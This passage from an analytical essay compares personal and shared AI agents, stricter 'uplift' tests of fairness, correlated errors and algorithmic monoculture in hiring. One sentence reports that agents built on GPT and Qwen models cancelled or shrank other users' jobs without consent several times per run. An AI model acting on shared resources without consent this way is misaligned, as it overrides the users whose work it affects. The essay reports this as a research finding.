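It might seem that a developer can avoid these trade-offs by giving each person an AI agent that works only for them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in four simulated settings where people share something scarce: a budget for running AI jobs, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a full clinic calendar, and a group order or booking. They compared teams of personal agents, which could message each other, with a single agent that served everybody. These are the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome in the first two settings and as a success rate in the clinic:

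| Setting | Opus 5, personal agents | Opus 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, personal agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the clinic setting, an outcome counted as a success only if an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the personal agents did.

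In that last result, the person with the request lost out too, so the developer doesn't face a trade-off there between serving that person and serving the group. Much of the loss came from poor coordination. In 94–99% of the group orders and bookings that went through, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view only 47–67% of the time. In the job-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

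Some fixes removed the gap with the shared agent. In the clinic, Opus 5's personal agents reached 95%, above the shared agent's 84%, when they were instructed to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish booking before ending the call. Teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. In group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

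The job budget also produced a conflict that better messaging wouldn't remove. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with these interventions usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without them. A rule against them would protect each user's jobs but might lower the total value of completed work.

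Paliskara and colleagues built the scenarios so that users' requests would compete, and their shared agent saw everyone's requests. People with private information or rival interests may not accept such an agent. The score in the first two settings is also a total, so a shared agent could score well while leaving one user's unimportant jobs undone.

### Requiring every type of user to gain

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, use a stricter test they call *uplift*, which a system passes only if every type of user does better on average with it than without it. They study systems that cut a long list of options to a shortlist, from which the user picks, sometimes making mistakes. A shortlist can help even when it doesn't exactly match the user's tastes, because it removes options they might have chosen by mistake.

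Maximising total welfare can fail this test badly. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the system with the highest total serves the 99%. Song and colleagues show that uplift sometimes requires randomness, while maximising the total never does.

Suppose a service shows each user a shortlist of two films, and three types of user, making up 60%, 30% and 10% of the audience, each have a different favourite. Users find their favourite half the time when they search alone and 90% of the time when it is on the shortlist. Always showing the two most popular films gives an average success rate of 81%, but the smallest group never finds its favourite. Rotating the three films equally gives every type a 60% success rate, which is better than searching alone. Showing the most popular film more often, while keeping the other two groups just above 50%, raises the average to almost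 68%. Requiring that every type do better than it would alone therefore lowers the average by at least 13 percentage points in this example.

If people could find their favourite film 70% of the time on their own, any shortlist of two would make at least one type less likely to find its favourite. There would still be three films for two places, so at least one type would find its film no more than 60% of the time. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation based on about 5,000 people's sushi rankings. Once people chose accurately enough, any fixed menu of three helped a smaller share of them. The menu with the highest total welfare helped far fewer people than the menu that followed the most common ranking, which did fairly well on both total welfare and the share of people helped.

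In another of their simulations, requiring uplift lowered the best achievable welfare by at most 3.5%, from 0.989 to 0.954. The loss was much smaller than in the film example because users in this simulation disagreed only about their top three of six options. The model assumes that everyone cares equally strongly about getting their favourite, and uplift protects types of people rather than individuals.

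### When protection is cheap

An institution that has so far maximised a single goal can usually protect individuals with little loss to that goal. At the profit-maximising cutoff, the last applicants accepted add almost no profit, so replacing a few of them with people who would benefit more barely reduces the total. The YouTube estimate follows this pattern, and so does the aripiprazole model, in which a slightly lower dose avoided most of the harm with little loss to the original goal. Each further step to protect individuals reduces the goal by more than the last.

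Protecting individuals also reduces the aggregate gain only a little when the people who most need protection are the ones who gain most. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) used surveys from 34 countries to design cash transfers based on characteristics that governments can check, such as housing materials. When transfers were designed to shrink the total shortfall below the poverty line, the gain in average log consumption was only 1% smaller than when they were designed to maximise that gain. Transfers aimed directly at reducing the number of poor people tend to favour households just below the line, and the shortfall-based transfers reduced that number at least as cheaply.

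In Kenya, by contrast, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) found in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* that choosing recipients of cash transfers only by how deprived they are is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. The results probably differ because the two studies measure benefits differently. The 34-country study assumes that a dollar adds a dollar to any household's spending power, while the Kenyan study estimated what the transfers did for different households and found that the most deprived didn't always gain the most. In an earlier version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) warned that a planner with simpler prediction models could reach a different conclusion, so the size of the trade-off also depends on the model.

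Among the cases with real data, the largest loss to the aggregate came in the job-training experiment, where prioritizing the lowest-earning quarter gained them far less than everyone else lost. Nearly all these estimates compare averages for groups or whole populations. They don't include the loss from guaranteeing that no individual is made worse off, which can be large simply because nobody knows who would be harmed, as with the cap on worst-case harm. Better information about who is at risk would reduce that loss, but a planner who cares only about the total has little reason to collect it.

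## Whether one system used everywhere does a different kind of harm

Using a system for more decisions at the same error rate increases the amount of harm but does not change the kind of harm. The argument that wide use causes a different kind of harm depends on whether the system's mistakes are correlated and whether its predictions change the outcomes they predict.

### Correlated errors

Suppose a system makes $N$ decisions, each with a probability $p$ of being wrong, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average number of victims is $Np$ whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from that average, is

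$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

A million decisions with a 1% error rate produce 10,000 victims on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 100, so the total will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. A correlation of 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation to about 9,950. This small correlation has such a large effect because a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs, and every pair adds a little to the variance.

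Suppose a software update has an even chance of harming nobody or harming 20,000 people. The average is 10,000, so a planner who only adds up expected victims would rate it the same as an update certain to harm 10,000. The difference matters to a city that has to find emergency housing for the victims, because it can staff an office for a steady 10,000 but not for a sudden 20,000. If 100 vendors shared the decisions equally and their errors were unrelated, the standard deviation of the number harmed would fall from 10,000 to about 1,000.

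Correlation also affects how errors are distributed among individuals. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 1,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers' errors are independent, almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same model, 100 people are rejected by every employer and the other 900 by none.

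The error rate is the same in both cases, but the harm differs because the first job offer is worth far more to a person than the tenth. A welfare function can reflect this difference if it uses each person's final situation instead of counting wrong decisions. But someone has to link the decisions about each person across employers, and no single employer can do that.

### When a rejection needs a justification

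Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that wide use also changes the moral position. They think that if one manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, the rule is foolish but wrongs nobody. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they apply the word to decisions that serve the employer's own goals badly. An applicant who complains of such a decision is claiming that the employer owes it to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in that duty. They allow that an employer may wrong applicants by dropping criteria it had promised to use, and that it wrongs people if it rejects them because of their race.

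When the same rule keeps a person out of most jobs or loans, the lost opportunity becomes a serious harm, and a serious harm needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, while an accurate rule helps employers reach their goals. Creel and Hellman doubt that this is enough to justify shutting someone out almost completely. Their argument resembles the contractualist demand that rules be justified to each person.

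It is less clear who owes the justification, since according to the first half of the argument no single employer has done anything wrong. The vendor and the state seem most likely to owe it. Creel and Hellman suggest that states should stop one company's algorithms from dominating hiring or lending, but they warn that competition may not be enough. Rival companies often train on the same data and so make the same mistakes. For example, developers of medical AI have disproportionately used data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) suggests that better data may itself lead competing companies towards the same predictions.

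The more a system restricts people, the more justification it should need. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a test from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls a decision point that controls access to opportunities a *bottleneck*. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if failing it is an absolute bar instead of one factor among several. By this test, a strict exam is a minor problem if one small firm uses it but a major one if every firm does, even if the exam is accurate.

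### How a better algorithm can leave every employer worse off

Employers can also lose from sharing an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can have its own managers rank the candidates or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. After ranking, the firms hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate left on its list.

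Here is an invented case with three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In one standard model of error, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let the factor be 2 for each firm's managers and 2.17 for the algorithm, which makes the algorithm slightly more accurate. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

| | The other firm uses its managers | The other firm uses the algorithm |
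|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its managers | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But when both use it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both relied on their managers. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With separate rankings, the second firm may correct the first firm's mistake. The best candidate goes without a job 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use their managers.

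Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing an algorithm can leave firms worse off however good their managers are, if a second independent ranking adds useful information and firms do better against less accurate competitors. The loss is tiny in one of their examples, where three firms each get 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, with two firms, the loss is about 4%. In some standard models of error, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

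*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage when firms freely choose among any number of shared and private rankings. The total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total. The proof splits the value of the best arrangement between candidates whom earlier firms would hire anyway and candidates who would still be available. At least one of these parts must be half the total or more. If it is the first, the firms already get that value. If it is the second, firms could get that value by switching rankings, so they must already be doing at least as well if none of them wants to switch. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put a pair of candidates in the right order than the wrong one. For rankings with systematic bias, the guarantee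 weakens and can disappear.

These models measure the value of the people hired, so they don't show what happens to those who are rejected.

### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, provides the best evidence on rejected applicants. They obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models recommended against 41.8% of applicants on average, and employers usually rejected those people without further review.

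The researchers compared how often people were rejected everywhere with how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. Suppose three positions have rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30%. With independent decisions, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%, of people who applied to all three would be rejected each time. A higher observed rate means that rejections fall on the same people more often than chance predicts.

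For every number of applications, the share of people who got no recommendation was higher than it would have been if each decision were independent and made at the average rejection rate. Among the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, about 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% under independent decisions. Among those who applied to exactly ten, the share was 4%, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

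Few people applied to different employers that used the same model, so most of the excess must have another source. One likely source is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly once would have had the same results used for every pymetrics employer they applied to during that time.

However, an excess over chance doesn't show that the models were wrong. If half of all applicants couldn't do any of the jobs, ten perfect and separate employers would reject the same half. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. Their comparison with an earlier experiment can't show that separate employers would treat real applicants independently. That experiment sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and rejections matched the independence baseline, but its designers had made the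 invented applicants about equally appealing, so employers had little to agree on.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on models for jobs they hadn't applied for. This produced scores for 939 people on 495 models, and everyone passed at least 52. By the rule of three, though, a sample of that size can't rule out that about 1 in 300 applicants would fail every model. People also apply for far fewer than 495 kinds of job. When the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic set of positions, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

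All of this evidence comes from one vendor, whose game-based tests may not resemble CV screening. The data also record recommendations, not who was hired.

### The defence of a shared system

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that most objections to a shared algorithm fail. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) They first argue that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, 10 will go without whether the employers share one ranking or use 90 different ones. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the first firm's runner-up may top the list once its first choice has taken a job.

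They concede that separate algorithms would get more people hired if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score. But that assumes there are more jobs under separate algorithms, and they see no reason to expect this.

A shared algorithm might exclude the same group of people every time. One reply is that separate algorithms can do this too. Suppose two firms each have one job to fill. One ranks Quinn first, Rosa second and Sam third, and the other ranks them in the opposite order, so Quinn and Sam get the jobs. Next year both firms reverse their rankings, and Rosa is left out again, despite being second on every list. Sharing an algorithm would be more dangerous for social groups if every available algorithm ranked some group last. If none did, separate algorithms would be more dangerous, because they can exclude a whole group that no algorithm ranked last.

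Some critics say that separate algorithms at least give more people a chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can also include randomness, and that fairness may not require equal chances for people with unequal qualifications. They add that under separate algorithms, people gain more by sending more applications, which favours those with the time and money to do so.

The hiring data can't be used to test the claim about the number of jobs. When pymetrics recommended against someone at ten positions, ten other people may have got the jobs. In the data, though, rejections were concentrated on some people more than would be expected by chance. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to change its rankings as people gain experience, but a system that reuses the same game results for 330 days can't do this during that time.

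The number of jobs filled is also only approximately fixed. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) models firms that see the same scores and can interview only a few people. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the top two candidates have a 90% and an 80% chance of passing. If both firms interview the top candidate, they make 0.9 hires on average, since only one of them can hire that person. If they interview different candidates, they average 1.7. To avoid this overlap, a firm would have to know whom its competitors are interviewing, and Baek and colleagues find that it generally can't work this out from its own records. They recommend that the platform tell firms how many others are pursuing each candidate.

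The argument is much weaker where nothing is scarce. If every court used a risk score that wrongly rated someone as dangerous, that person could go to jail without anyone else going free in their place. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine to future work because these fields have a different structure.

They also argue that a shared system is easier to audit, since outcomes depend on one ranking instead of the interplay of many. The pymetrics study partly supports this. Across all positions, models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 below which US regulators start to suspect discrimination. But when the researchers examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications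 from Black people. Nobody could have found this pattern without records from many employers in one place. Even so, the researchers depended on pymetrics agreeing to share those records, and the company had previously analyzed only the combined figures.

### Lost information

Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that a shared system learns less. Suppose a hiring platform stops showing a good candidate because the first few recruiters happened to scroll past. If each good candidate has a 20% chance of such an unlucky start, a shared platform will lose 20% of good candidates this way. Three independent platforms would all lose the same person only 0.8% of the time. They also prove a related result for systems that always choose whatever looks best so far. Over a long enough period, a single system with shared information is more likely than several separate ones to fail to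 identify the better of two options.

They give reasons to think the problem is smaller in practice. Large platforms show some uncertain options to learn about them. In hiring, firms can't all hire the same person, so they have to try candidates further down the list. But separate algorithms did better than a shared one in their simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring.

The pymetrics data can't show how much information employers lost, because nobody observed how rejected applicants would have performed. Such a loss is plausible, though, because the company trained its models on people who already had the job. If a model rejected an unusual applicant who would have done well, there was no performance data to correct the mistake.

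### Predictions that change what they predict

Feedback can make a widely used system harmful even when its predictions are accurate. Researchers call it *performative prediction* when a prediction influences the outcome it is about. Suppose lenders charge more to people they consider risky, and the higher charges make those people more likely to default. For one group of borrowers, let the share who default be

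$$d=0.10+k\,\hat d$$

where $\hat d$ is the share the model predicts and $k$ is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. With $k=0.5$, a model that predicts 10% will see 15% default. After retraining it predicts 15% and sees 17.5%, and the cycle continues until it predicts 20% and sees 20%. The model is now exactly right, yet half of the defaults result from charges based on its own predictions. A test of accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

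The value of $k$ depends on how many lenders use the model. If only a few do, most borrowers can get a better price elsewhere, and $k$ might be 0.05. The prediction then settles at about 10.5%. If every lender used the same model, there would be almost twice as many defaults. This is the clearest way that wide use changes a harm instead of multiplying it, although the size of the effect in any real market has to be measured. Lenders could estimate $k$ by offering the standard price to a random sample of people the model rates as risky.

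Something similar may happen in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that employers are less likely to interview people who have been unemployed for a long time. If a shared model rejects someone everywhere, that person may be left with an employment gap that later models count against them.

Feedback can also make a prediction false. If a navigation app shows every driver that a side street is clear, the street will soon be jammed.

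### Remedies and their costs

Creel and Hellman propose *randomisation*, in which a vendor keeps several models that perform about equally well and picks one at random for each decision. Suppose one model rejects only Tess among the qualified applicants, and another rejects only Uri. If ten employers all use the first model, Tess gets no interviews. If each employer tosses a coin between the two models, the chance that all ten reject her is 1 in 1,024.

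Randomisation doesn't change the employers' average number of mistakes here, because each model makes one. But Uri now misses about half the interviews he would have had. If the second model overlooked three people instead of one, the employers' average would double from one to two. Randomisation also gives different answers to people with identical records, which makes a decision harder to explain, and it doesn't help anyone all the models overlook.

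Employers could instead use *varied models* permanently, each choosing its own. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on how many different models can perform equally well on the same task. This makes variety possible without much loss of accuracy, but training many large models is expensive. Advice to applicants also becomes less reliable. A bank might tell someone to pay off a credit card to qualify for a loan, then replace its model with one that rejects them for a short employment history. If the models share training data, their errors may still be correlated.

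An *ensemble* that averages several models addresses the loss of information. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Hedden and Raghavan found that firms hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. Firms did nearly as well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all used a single shared one. Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only about 21%.

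Averaging requires someone to collect every separate assessment, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. If one firm uses a personality test and another has its managers read each CV, the combined system has to pay for both. An averaged score should make fewer mistakes than one model, but it is still a single score, so anyone it misjudges will get the same wrong answer everywhere, which is what randomisation is meant to prevent. An institution therefore has to decide whether it cares more about reducing the number of mistakes or about not repeating them on the same people.

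*Appeals* correct individual mistakes without changing the model. In Creel and Hellman's example, a lender refuses Jane Doe because of a bankruptcy that never happened. If the lender explains its reason, she can have the record corrected. The workload depends mainly on how many people appeal. At the pymetrics rejection rate, a million applications would produce 418,000 rejections. If 5% of those rejected appealed and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 7,000 hours, or roughly four full-time staff for a year. Reviewing every rejection would take about 80 staff. Correlated errors make staffing harder to plan, because a faulty update can produce a year's worth of appeals in a week.

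One advantage of a shared system is that the vendor can correct an error for every employer at once. But Tess would first have to know that the same vendor had scored her for all ten jobs.
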